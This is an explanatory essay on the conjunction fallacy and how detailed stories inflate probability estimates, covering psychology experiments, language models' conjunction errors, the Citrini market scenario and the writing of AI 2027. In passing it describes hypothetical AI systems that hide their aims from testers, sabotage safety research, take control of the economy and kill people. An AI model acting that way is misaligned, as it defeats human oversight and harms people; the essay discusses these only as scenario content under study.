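A cause or motive raises the estimate most when it explains the event well, is fairly likely in itself, and would not have occurred to the reader. In one problem, the police are investigating Mr P., a businessman with a conviction for smuggling. Only 23% of students thought it more likely that he had killed one of his employees than that he was a drug addict. When the statement added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% thought the killing more likely. The oil example had a smaller effect than the Polish one, perhaps because a large fall in consumption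 already makes people think of high prices.

### Did people misunderstand the question?

People who see both statements may take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and *not* a feminist, in which case the longer statement could be more probable. But in the between-group version, nobody sees a second statement that could suggest this reading. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes this point about the Polish case in *Conjunction Fallacy*.

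A test with doctors also contradicted this reading. The doctors ranked how likely a patient with a blood clot in the lung was to have various symptoms. On average, 91% of answers to problems of this kind ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. Tversky and Kahneman then asked 62 of the doctors whether they had taken each symptom to be the patient's only one, and 60 said they had not.

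Another possible cause of the error is how people understand the word "probability". Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich and then asked them to explain the word to an imaginary person who didn't know it. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who broke the conjunction rule gave no mathematical explanation. Most explanations were words such as "possibility" or "conceivability". A non-mathematical reading seems sensible, because the description of Linda would be pointless in a question about pure logic.

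Hertwig and Gigerenzer then asked another 20 students how many women out of 200 like Linda are bank tellers, how many are feminists, and how many are both. None of the 20 broke the conjunction rule. In earlier studies, the median error rate was 87% when people ranked the statements by probability and 17% when they estimated numbers of people. Hertwig and Gigerenzer attribute part of this gap to the difference between ranking and estimating, and much of the rest to the word "probability".

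How people interpret the word "probability" can't be the whole explanation, because Tversky and Kahneman also found the fallacy in a bet whose instructions did not mention probability. Students could win $25 if the sequence they chose turned up somewhere in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same with an extra green at the start, so it could never turn up unless the shorter one did too. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence. The extra green made its mix of colors look more like the die's.

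Counting doesn't always remove the error either. Daniel Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig tested their disagreement over this together in 2001, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated that work in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), with 1,032 people who each answered only one version of the question. On average, people estimated that 9.9 of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, while others estimated that 18.8 are bank tellers and feminists. When the wording ruled out reading "and" as adding the two groups together, the estimate was 19.6. The error did not appear for a second character, James, a rebellious craftsman from a Bohemian family. People expected 18.4 of 100 people like him to be Republicans, and 15.2 to be Republicans and artists.

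These results are compatible. In the Munich experiment, each person estimated all three numbers and could see that one group lay inside another. In the later study, each person saw only one question and had nothing to compare it with. Readers of a published scenario are usually in the second situation, because the author rarely puts the headline claim next to the story and asks how probable each one is.

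### What people may be judging instead

Tversky and Kahneman think people judge representativeness, meaning how closely Linda resembles a typical feminist bank teller. When a separate group ranked the statements by resemblance, their average ranks had a correlation of 0.98 with the probability ranks.

Tentori, Crupi and Russo proposed in 2013 that people confuse how probable a claim is with how strongly the evidence supports it. Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2023) describe the main test of this proposal in *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation*. Participants learned that a person has a degree in violin performance, then judged whether the person was more likely to be an expert mountaineer or an expert mountaineer with an added detail. For some, the detail was "gives music lessons", which is uncommon in general but much more likely given the degree. For others, it was "owns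 an umbrella", which is likely for anybody. More people rated the detailed description likelier when it mentioned music lessons, so the high probability of an added detail is not enough to explain the error.

Fisk and colleagues then asked 80 people to estimate probabilities and to rate how strongly the evidence supported each claim. Contrary to the support theory, people who thought that the degree strongly supported the music lessons were not significantly more likely to make the error. In two problems without a description, where one part of the pair supports the other, people who saw a stronger link did make the error more often, but only in the more flexible of two statistical models. This is weak evidence against the theory, which still has a good experiment in its favour.

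A related proposal is that people judge how coherent the claims are. Jönsson and Shogenji, the latter of whom proposed the coherence ratio, defend it in *A unified account of the conjunction fallacy by coherence* (2019). They say it explains both the Linda problem and the cases with a stated cause, and is simpler and easier to test than the support theory. If they are right, people who call a scenario likely may mean that its parts fit together. Trpin and Hartmann object in *Explaining the Conjunction Fallacy* that accounts of this kind have odd consequences for untested cases.

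One simpler explanation is that people take a weighted average of the parts' probabilities. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* treats this as one of two likely mechanisms, along with support from evidence. An average of two probabilities lies between them, so the combined story would seem likelier than its less likely part. But averaging can't explain one of Tversky and Kahneman's results. They described a student runner whose best mile took 4 minutes 6 seconds. Of 96 students, 48% thought he was more likely to both run a fast second half and finish in under four minutes than to do either one.

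The other explanation is that people reason correctly about probabilities but make random errors, which reverse the order most often when the two probabilities are close together. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, used a poker-chip game that can test this. A single player wins by drawing a chip of the right colour, and a team of two wins only if both members do. Participants knew how many chips of each colour everyone had. Judging the team more likely to win is an error, because one of its members always has the same chips as the single player.

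| Single player's chance | Team's chance | Errors (82 adults) | Errors (130 adults) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| 75% | 56% | 27% | 42% |
| 25% | 6% | 30% | 43% |
| 25% | 19% | 60% | 55% |

Errors were rarest when the gap was widest and most common when it was narrowest, as we would expect from random error. Averaging also fits the results. In the last row, the team's two members have chances of 25% and 75%, which average to 50%, well above the single player's 25%. Marshall and Meins themselves think that people favour whichever side has a player who is likely to win.

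Simple random error can't explain the Linda result, though. If errors are equally likely to push any estimate up or down, people will judge the less probable statement more likely at most half the time, not 85% of the time. Such errors also wouldn't make one group's average estimate three times as high as another's. A defender of the random-error explanation has to add that people make larger errors about combinations than about single events.

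*Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* calls it remarkable that such a well-known effect still has no generally accepted explanation. For scenarios, it may not matter much which account is right, because resemblance, support and coherence all tend to rise when an author adds a fitting detail, though the scenario's probability never does.

### How often people make the error

The newest error rates for the Linda problem are well below those from 1983. Marshall and Meins asked British psychology students to rate each statement from 0 to 100, and found error rates of 37% among 82 students and 45% among another 130. Fisk and colleagues found 36% with a similar scale, but an earlier study using such a scale had found 70%.

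Rating instead of ranking explains some of the fall in the error rate since 1983, but not the fall from 70%. Psychology students may also have seen this famous problem before. Linda's description still matters, as it did in the original experiments. In the group of 130, 19% made the error when they knew only her name, and 45% did once they had read the description.

More careful thought helps with some problems. When Marshall and Meins had 76 students think aloud in a third experiment, the students made fewer errors about people like Linda but not about the poker chips. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues (2020) also found the error when people judged physical events in videos, so it isn't limited to questions about personality.

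The conjunction fallacy is also more common when the story suits the reader's outlook. According to PsyPost's *Conspiracy theorists and religious people are more likely to commit a conjunction fallacy* (2021), a study led by Albert Wabnegger found that people with stronger conspiracy beliefs made more such errors about coronavirus conspiracies, and people who were more religious made more about miraculous healings.

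### Does the error carry over to AI scenarios?

None of these experiments used a forecast about AI, so they are only indirect evidence that the fallacy affects judgments of AI scenarios. The evidence is still fairly strong, because the Istanbul forecasters were professionals judging rare political events and the doctors were working in their own field.

Many AI scenarios also have the features that raised probability estimates most in the 1983 experiments. They give a cause for an event that readers may find hard to picture, and often a cause they would not have thought of.

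Two things could make the effect smaller. Someone who has read a lot about AI risk knows the usual routes to a loss of control, so naming one of them may add little, as with oil prices. A person who studies a long scenario for an hour may also reason more carefully than a student filling in a questionnaire. But Wabnegger's results suggest that people who already expect an AI disaster may be more prone to the error when the story ends in one, and optimists when the story ends well.

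In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky applies the finding to predictions about technology, warning that futurists can make a forecast sound more plausible by adding details that make it less probable. He bases this on earlier experiments and does not test it himself.

### Language models

Scenario teams now also use language models, as in the simulated expert panel on Germany's energy transition. Whether the models also commit the conjunction fallacy depends heavily on how the question is asked.

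The better models usually follow the conjunction rule when a question tests it explicitly. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested models on 50 conjunction items in English. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke the rule, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it in 5% of cases, and Mistral Large in 10%. Haiku's rate reached 15% in Chinese. Older models did worse. *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025) found that models often chose the more compelling story over the more probable statement.

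Some of the good results may come from memory, because the Linda problem appears often in models' training text. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave the model Jev an original and an edited version of a conjunction task, 500 times each. Both versions offered two options, that a person has a certain job or that the person has that job and also belongs to an activist group. Jev was right all 500 times on the original and wrong all 500 times on the edited version.

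Other tests gave similar results. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered the Linda puzzle so that the description already states that she is an active feminist, and the question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist. The paper gives the answer from OpenAI's o1 model as an example of the original puzzle influencing a model's response to the new one. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested eight models on probability problems in general. Accuracy fell by over 20% when they disguised the familiar wording.

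The between-group version is closer to how a team would use a model to rate a finished scenario. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports separate ratings of the two Linda statements by people and by six models. People rated the feminist bank teller 2.43 and the bank teller 3.38, on a scale where lower numbers apparently mean more probable. All six models' ratings differed in the same direction, with one of the widest gaps for DeepSeek V4-Flash (2.46 against 4.72). But a digital twin is a model that answers as a particular person would, so the models may have been imitating a human error instead of making their own.

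Language models' forecasts show a related weakness. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for the probabilities of events based on stock returns, then calculated how much a gambler could be certain of winning by betting against the answers. The models were substantially incoherent, and irrelevant details could make them about ten times more incoherent. *Latent Coherence* (2026) explains that such a forecaster's answers depend on how the question is divided up. A team could therefore get one probability for a loss of control by asking directly, and a different one by asking about each route to it and adding up the results.

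### What a reader may have learned

The analyst who gave the five-detail story 10% and the short statement only 5% has to change at least one of these numbers, but the conjunction rule doesn't determine which. The analyst could lower the story to 5% or less, or raise the short statement to 10% or more.

Raising the estimate for the short statement is right if the story describes a route that the analyst had overlooked and that is as probable as the analyst now thinks. Perhaps the original 5% covered theft and sabotage, and the analyst had never considered that a model might learn to hide its aims from testers. The short statement must be at least as probable as the story, so a better estimate for the story can correct the estimate for the short statement. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on its probability,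 but they object to using scenarios as the main tool for estimating probabilities.

The Polish experiment can be read the same way. No forecaster in Istanbul saw both versions, so no individual broke the rule. Those who judged only the diplomatic break may not have thought of Poland, in which case their 0.14% was too low and the other group's 0.47% may have been reasonable. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* argues more generally that people learn from the added detail. This defence doesn't work for the direct version of the Linda problem, where the same person judges both statements with the same information.

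A third group would help to show whether people learned something from the longer version or made an error. Its members would read about the invasion of Poland and then estimate only the probability of a diplomatic break, whatever its cause. If their estimate were at least as high as the one for the invasion and the break together, they would have learned something from the longer version, or at least changed their minds consistently. If it stayed near 0.14%, the higher estimate for the longer version would clearly be an error. The same design would work for a loss of control of AI, with one group judging the short statement, one the full story, and one the short statement after reading the story.

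## Why imagined and well-told futures seem more likely

Several experiments come close to including the third group that the Polish study lacked. People imagined or heard about one event and then judged how likely it was. They weren't given a longer statement to compare it with, so they couldn't break the conjunction rule. Imagining or hearing about the event still changed their judgements, often without giving them any new facts.

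### Imagining one outcome

Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine the result. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did those who imagined Gerald Ford winning. Some students also had to explain the result they had imagined, but they made the same predictions as those who only pictured it. Imagining the result therefore seems to have been enough to make it seem more likely, whereas earlier researchers had thought that explaining an event makes it seem likely because people invent causes for it.

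Carroll attributes this to the availability heuristic, a rule of thumb by which people judge an event likely if it comes easily to mind. The second study, in which 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions, gave weaker support. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record.

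If events seem more likely when they are easy to imagine, then trying to imagine a hard-to-picture event should make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested this in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985). Students read that an illness was spreading on campus, with symptoms that were either easy to imagine, such as headaches and aching muscles, or hard to imagine, such as vague disorientation and an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the symptoms, those who imagined having the easy ones thought they were more likely to catch the illness, and those who tried to imagine the hard ones thought they were less likely to.

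The effect can also change what people do. Sherman and colleagues describe an earlier study in which some homeowners imagined enjoying a cable television service while others only heard about its benefits. About 47% of those who imagined it later subscribed, compared with 20% of those who only heard about it.

How easily an event comes to mind is often a sensible guide to its probability, since we have encountered common events many times, but it is a poor guide to events without a precedent. How easily somebody can picture a developer losing control of an AI system depends on the films they have seen and the skill of whoever wrote the scenario. A reader who sees only the short statement may try to picture it, fail, and rate it too low. The five-detail story is easier to picture and so may raise the estimate, but neither the low rating nor the increase comes from evidence about AI.

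### The same evidence in a different order

The way evidence is told affects even jurors, who have real evidence to weigh. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed the story model, which holds that jurors turn the evidence into a story about what happened and then pick the verdict that matches it. In interviews, jurors who chose different verdicts told different stories. In a memory test, jurors tended to "recognise" sentences that fitted their verdict, including some they had never heard. But jurors might instead choose a verdict first and then invent a story to justify it.

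To find out whether the story causes the verdict, Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, played 130 students a recorded summary of a real murder trial. The summary had 50 statements for the prosecution and 50 for the defence, which argued that the defendant had acted in self-defence. Each side's statements came either in the order in which the events had happened ("story order") or in the order in which the witnesses had given them in court. This is the share of students who chose "guilty":

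| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

All the students heard the same statements, and the order was not evidence of what the defendant had done. Yet the conviction rate was 47 percentage points higher when only the prosecution's statements were in story order than when only the defence's were. With roughly 30 students in each group, the difference between 59% and 63% could easily be due to chance, but a difference of 47 points could not.

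Mock jurors in a later experiment remembered the evidence equally well in either order, so better memory for stories does not seem to explain the effect.

In *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, an essay on Simpson's murder trial, Hastie and Pennington (1996) list what makes jurors accept a story. It should cover the evidence and be coherent, meaning consistent, plausible and complete. A plausible story matches what typically happens in the world, so "coherence" here includes something like a base rate. A complete story has all its expected parts, including motives. Leaving out a motive therefore makes a story less convincing, though never less probable.

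Under the model, a juror who finds two coherent stories should also be less confident in either. But in the experiment, students who heard both sides in story order were more confident than the rest, whichever verdict they chose. Pennington and Hastie admit that they had not predicted this, but they take it as further evidence that the strength of the rival story matters. It may matter, but the effect is the opposite of what their model implies. Perhaps people who can easily follow both sides feel that they have weighed the case properly. If readers of scenarios react the same way, publishing five well-told futures instead of one may not make them less sure of their favourite.

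Good stories also draw attention away from their sources. In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington conclude that consistency and plausibility sway jurors, who give too little weight to the credibility of witnesses and the strength of each inference. They observed only four judges, on two cases, but those judges spent much more time on credibility than the jurors did. For an AI scenario, the equivalent of a witness's credibility is the author's record on each factor, which readers can't judge from the story itself.

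Detail can weaken a case in court in a way that it seldom weakens a published scenario. The prosecution in the Simpson trial committed itself early to a detailed account of the police investigation, and the defence then found many small inconsistencies in it. Nobody has the job of finding inconsistencies in a published scenario, though a critic may take the trouble to look for them.

This research has two limits when applied to AI scenarios. Most of it concerns ordinary criminal trials, and Hastie and Pennington had not studied politically charged ones, which are arguably closer to the debate over AI. Jurors are also reconstructing the past, so story order may help them understand evidence that really does fit together, whereas the events in a scenario fit because the author chose them.

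### What scenario exercises do to forecasts

Companies use scenarios partly to correct overconfidence. A manager might be 90% sure that oil will cost between $60 and $80 a barrel next year, but people who give such ranges tend to be wrong far more than 10% of the time. A story in which the price reaches $130 makes a wider range seem reasonable.

Paul Schoemaker, who worked on scenario planning at Shell, tested the effects of scenarios in 1993 with two experiments on confidence ranges and two on the coherence of people's beliefs. Scenarios widened the ranges. Schoemaker thinks they work by using one bias against another. Because of the conjunction fallacy, a detailed story makes an extreme outcome seem more likely than it is, which helps to offset people's tendency to ignore extremes. The two errors cancel only if they are about the same size, which nobody running a workshop can check.

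Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found the opposite in 1996. Forecasters in their study became more confident after reading scenarios. The two studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Someone who has widened a range has good reason to be more confident that the answer lies inside it. The participants in both studies were students, so neither result is strong evidence about experienced planners.

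Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a book on two decades of political forecasts, includes exercises in which specialists judged possible futures for Canada and Japan. They first gave probabilities for broad outcomes, such as whether Canada would hold together or Quebec would secede. Then they broke these into more specific scenarios and imagined how each could come about. Afterward, many of them gave mutually exclusive futures probabilities that added up to well over 1.

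The experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and readily change their minds, inflated their estimates the most. The hedgehogs, who see the world through one big idea, changed their estimates less because they dismissed futures that did not fit it. So the exercise did little for the people who most needed to open their minds, and it led the open-minded ones to consider too many futures likely at once.

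### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory, published in 1994, predicts totals like these. It says that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can therefore get different probabilities. Each description has a level of support, s, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. When somebody compares A with its alternative B:

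judged probability of A = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Breaking the description of an event into its parts, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, usually makes the event seem more likely. It reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten and makes the ones they remembered more vivid.

Suppose that an analyst considers four futures, exactly one of which must come true by 2035:

- AI progress stalls.
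- Progress continues and governments cooperate.
- Progress continues, governments race, and developers keep control.
- Progress continues, governments race, and a developer loses control.

Each future has a support of 3 when the analyst reads a story about it. When judging one future, however, the analyst lumps the other three together as "something else happens", which has a support of 6 rather than 9. The judged probability is then 3 ÷ (3 + 6), or 33%. The probabilities of the four futures, each judged this way, add up to 133%.

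If the analyst instead compares all four stories at once and divides 100% among them, each gets 3 ÷ 12, or 25%. The total is now correct, but the shares still depend on how well each story is told. If the last story has more scenes and better characters, and so a support of 6, it gets 6 ÷ 15, or 40%, even though the analyst has learned nothing more about AI.

Most AI risk scenarios describe only the bad outcome in detail. Suppose "a developer loses control" has a support of 10 and "no developer loses control" has 90, which gives a loss of control a probability of 10%. Describing four routes to a loss of control might raise its support to 18 and its probability to 18 ÷ 108, or about 17%. If someone then described the ways of keeping control just as fully, and their support rose in the same proportion, to 162, the probability of losing control would return to 10%.

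It would be wrong to conclude that the estimate before unpacking is always the better one. In one of Tversky and Koehler's studies, students estimated the causes of a randomly chosen death in the United States:

| Cause of death | Estimated as a whole | Sum of the estimates for its parts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural (heart disease, cancer, other natural causes) | 58% | 73% |
| Unnatural (accident, homicide, other unnatural causes) | 32% | 53% |

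More than nine in ten of these deaths were natural, so unpacking moved the first estimate towards the truth and the second away from it. Unpacking raises estimates whether or not they are too low, and only outside information, in this case death statistics, shows which ones were too low.

MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes a COVID-19 exercise by Alyssa Sinclair and colleagues that combined imagination with local risk figures. In the main study, 735 people imagined a scenario about the virus, estimated the risk of meeting an infected person, and then learned the actual figure for their area. People who had underestimated the risk raised their estimates, and imagining a relevant scenario beforehand made the correction larger. The change lasted for at least one to three weeks. Here the story made people pay attention to the figure, which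 they used to judge how far to change their estimates. AI scenarios have no equivalent of a local infection rate, but their writers could put measured facts next to the story, such as how often current models evade a safety test.

### Taleb, Bostrom and Nordmann

Three critics of stories about the future are often cited alongside these experiments. What they offer is argument, and it needs separate weighing.

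In *The Black Swan* (2007), Nassim Nicholas Taleb describes the narrative fallacy, our tendency to tie facts together with an explanation and then think we understand them better than we do. He is mostly concerned with the past. Someone who reads a neat account of why a war or a market crash happened will think that such events are easier to foresee than they are. Scenarios may mislead readers in a similar way, because a smooth chain of causes hides the points where events could go differently.

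Nick Bostrom described good-story bias in a 2002 paper on human extinction. If films and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, we will overrate the futures that make good entertainment, because they are familiar. Few films show humanity ending suddenly, with no warning and no heroes, although Bostrom thinks this may be much more probable than people fighting off an army of robots. He advises giving more credence to dull futures and less to dramatic ones.

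Evidence from juries gives some support to the idea that well-told futures seem more likely. Hastie and Pennington found that to many jurors "kidnapping" means a stolen child, a ransom note and a drop of money. Kidnappings that don't fit this pattern lead to fewer convictions, though they are legally the same crime. Similarly, an AI rebellion may seem more real than a slow loss of control in which companies hand over decisions because it is cheaper. Bostrom advises correcting for this effect but doesn't say how large the correction should be. A dramatic future can also be likely, and its drama is not evidence against it.

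In 2007 the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticized what he called speculative ethics, especially of nanotechnology and human enhancement. Such an argument starts with "if this technology becomes possible" but then says the consequences demand attention now, as though the technology were sure to arrive. A reader of Fast–Race–Lost makes the same mistake when they treat the chance of losing control in a fast race as the overall chance of losing control.

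Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) apply the complaint to AI in *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk. They find that many bold claims have little support and that a considerable share of the papers link loss of control to machine consciousness or something like it. That link does look borrowed from fiction, but nothing in the five-detail story requires the model to be conscious.

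But the review covers what scholars wrote, not what readers came to believe, and it leaves out the blogs, books and reports in which most AI scenarios appear. Nordmann's complaint is a good objection to treating the condition as already met, but a weak objection to acting before it is met. People insure houses that will probably never burn down. Whether a risk deserves attention depends on the probability of the "if", the harm that would follow and the cost of preparing, and a critic who only points out the "if" has not estimated any of these.

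Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to about 10,800 people in three online experiments, published in 2025. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, without making them less worried about present harms such as bias. However, the experiments tested headlines rather than stories, and were not designed to compare stories with plain arguments.

Researchers could adapt the mock trial to make the comparison. They could give some readers the events of a published AI scenario in story order, and give others the same events sorted under headings for companies, governments and safety. If the two groups differed in how likely they thought the scenario's main claim was, the difference would come from how the events were presented.

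### A scenario that readers took for a forecast

On 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published an essay in the form of a memo from June 2028. In it, AI agents replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers. Companies spend the money they save on more AI, which leads to more layoffs. People who lost good salaries stop spending and default on their mortgages. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500 index of American shares falls by 38%. The preface (reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*) calls the essay "a scenario, not a prediction", and its authors hope it will leave readers better prepared for unlikely disasters.

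On the Monday, the S&P 500 lost 1% and the Dow Jones index 1.7%, according to 2 News' *Financial Markets Wall Street* (2026). The market commentator James DePorre (2026) called the essay the primary reason for the selling, though he noted that its authors had said it was not a prediction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested more cautiously that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

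"Partly" is right, because much else happened that day. President Trump had just raised tariffs, which 2 News mentions first. Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026) attributes a 13.1% fall in IBM's shares to new coding tools from Anthropic, and a 7.2% fall in American Express's shares to research on job losses from AI. American Express lends to well-paid professionals, so it would suffer in Citrini's story, and its fall is the best sign that the essay itself moved prices.

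Even that doesn't show that investors took the scenario for a forecast. If the scenario would cut share prices by 38%, an investor whose estimate of its probability rises by 2.6 percentage points should pay about 1% less for shares (0.026 × 38% ≈ 1%). An investor whose estimate rose from 1% to 3.6% would still think the scenario very unlikely. So a 1% fall is compatible with readers considering a neglected risk, as the preface asked.

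How people wrote about the essay is better evidence. In *People are getting fake news on their phones*, Lichtenberg (2026), the business editor of *Fortune*, observed that the story "risked mutating into fact" as it spread, although Citrini had labelled it a scenario. Two days later, Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* called the essay fiction but then said that Citrini "predicts" trouble in private lending and is "forecasting" defaults by software companies. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, also treated the essay as a forecast. In its rebuttal, the firm mocked the idea that anyone could infer the future of employment "with significant certainty" from a hypothetical scenario, a claim Citrini had not made. By the end of the week, Fortune (2026) wrote that viral doomsday essays "seemed to become reality".

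Citadel answered the story with outside information. Job advertisements for software engineers were 11% higher than a year before, and daily use of AI at work was stable. These figures are evidence against a collapse already under way in February 2026, but much weaker evidence against one that would start later.

Several critics also thought the story did not hold together. Robert Armstrong of the *Financial Times* pointed out that if AI greatly increases output, then consumption, investment or some other kind of spending must rise to match. The economist Tyler Cowen asked where AI companies' revenue would come from if hardly anyone could afford what they sold. Citadel argued that the scenario requires wages to collapse and the owners of AI to spend almost none of their profits, which is logically possible but has no historical precedent.

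A milder version of the scenario survives these objections. Armstrong quoted the analyst Paul Kedrosky on "Engels' pause", a period of the Industrial Revolution when British output per person grew but wages did not. Workers could lose out this way for years without a 38% market crash or a wave of mortgage defaults, so the headline claim that AI could hurt workers badly may be true even if Citrini's chain of events is impossible.

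The essay still gripped its readers, probably because each step follows naturally from the one before. Layoffs save money, companies reinvest savings, and people without salaries spend less. Checking the steps one pair at a time would not reveal the conflict. To find it, a reader has to add up all the spending in the economy.

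## AI 2027: how a detailed scenario was chosen and what probability it carries

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as a forecast, unlike Citrini's scenario, which many readers mistook for one. They said they were aiming for predictive accuracy, and they filled the story with dates and numbers. Most of the period before its dramatic events has now passed, so readers can check a good part of it.

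The story begins in mid-2025 with AI agents that are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026, such systems make AI research progress 1.5 times as fast at OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field. In early 2027, China steals OpenBrain's best model. Over that year, OpenBrain's systems go from automating all coding to superintelligence, meaning they are much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Staff see signs that the systems are sabotaging safety research, an employee leaks the evidence, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and the systems, which have goals of their own, take control of the economy and kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design, and its lead of a few months is enough to make its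 systems do what people want.

### How the team wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project. The forecaster Eli Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024. The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until it reached an ending. It then discarded that version and repeated the process. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a situation in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 people.

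The parts of AI 2027 fit together because the team chose each period to follow from the one before, rather than filtering a grid of combinations as the Centre for Future Generations did. Their fit is therefore not evidence for the story. Reviewers can catch mistakes in a draft, but a reviewer's finding it convincing is not independent evidence for it.

Alongside the story, the team published forecasts of computing power, of the AI's goals, and of when each milestone would arrive. In AXRP's *50*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland explains that the story was based directly on only some of them. The computing forecast went more or less straight into the story, as did the most likely entry on a list of possible AI goals. The team mostly made the date forecasts later, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant rewriting a lot of it. These forecasts influenced the spacing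 between milestones, but otherwise they mainly explained the reasoning behind a story that already existed.

The team wrote the race ending first and says it was not aiming for a particular ending. It then wrote a second to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Lifland adds that a single ending might have made the team look more confident than it was. But the two endings share everything up to the committee's vote, so they reflect uncertainty only about the vote and what follows. If the first two and a half years go differently, both endings will be wrong.

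For a while the team tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving the technical problem in two or three months. Every version needed geopolitical assumptions that seemed unrealistic, and Lifland counts this as something the team learned. The failed attempts are some evidence that such an ending is unlikely, since working through the politics in detail can reveal an obstacle that a looser discussion would miss. But the evidence is not strong, because the difficulty of writing a story also depends on what the writers think of.

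Finally, the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. Lifland thinks this contributed greatly to the scenario's success. Judging by experiments on stories and belief, the rewriting may also have made the events seem more likely, without changing their actual probability.

### What the team claimed about its probability

Kokotajlo and colleagues called the AI 2027 scenario one of many possible futures, and nobody on the team presented the whole story as likely. According to Lifland, they tried to make it as plausible as they could at that level of detail. On the big questions (when superhuman AI arrives, whether it is misaligned, how far governments get involved), they wrote what they thought most likely. To fill in the rest, they had to invent specifics they knew were improbable.

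Lifland's main example is the AI's goals. In the scenario, the systems come to value things that are useful for almost any purpose for their own sake. The team forced itself to name a specific goal, and Lifland recalls giving this one a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

The scenario's date, 2027, was the team's modal (single most likely) year at publication, but its median forecasts were later. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, explains that Kokotajlo's median for the period of rapid self-improvement was 2027 when the project started. By publication it had moved to 2028, and the other members' medians ranged from the late 2020s to the early 2030s. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about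 a 20% chance that things move at least that quickly.

The most likely year for an event can come well before the median when a forecast includes a long tail of late dates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives forecasts for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it arrives by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. So 40% of his probability falls within about two and a half years, and the next 40% is spread over four decades. His most likely year must therefore be an early one, but he still thought the automated coder would more likely than not arrive after that year.

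If the date has a probability of about 20% and the AI's specific goal has a probability of at most 20%, the probability of both is at most about 20%, or at most about 4% if they are independent. Adding the theft, the leak, the vote or the weapon can only lower it.

### The most probable path is not a typical one

The obvious rule for writing a story period by period is to choose whatever is most likely to happen next at each step. The section on cross-impact balances gave an example in which this rule misses the most probable scenario. Lifland raises a different problem, which remains even when the rule finds that scenario.

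Suppose there is a 3% chance each month of some drastic event, such as a war, a crash or a sudden ban. In any given month, the most likely outcome is that no such event happens, so an author who picks the most likely outcome every month for three years writes a story with no drastic events. But the probability of three years without one is 0.97^36, or about 33%, so the chance of at least one is about 67%.

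The smooth path is still more probable than any other single path. It is 32 times as probable as a path with one shock in a particular month, which has a probability of only about 1%. But there are 36 one-shock paths, one for each month, and their combined probability is 37%. Exactly one shock is therefore slightly more probable than none, and two or more shocks account for the remaining 29%.

A scenario without surprises is unrealistic, but any particular surprise the author adds is also unlikely. Some readers of AI 2027 objected that its story runs too smoothly, and Lifland largely agrees. The team tried to keep the story from being too normal, but he thinks it probably should have included more drastic events. He also expects that critics would have attacked each one as far-fetched, and each would have been unlikely on its own.

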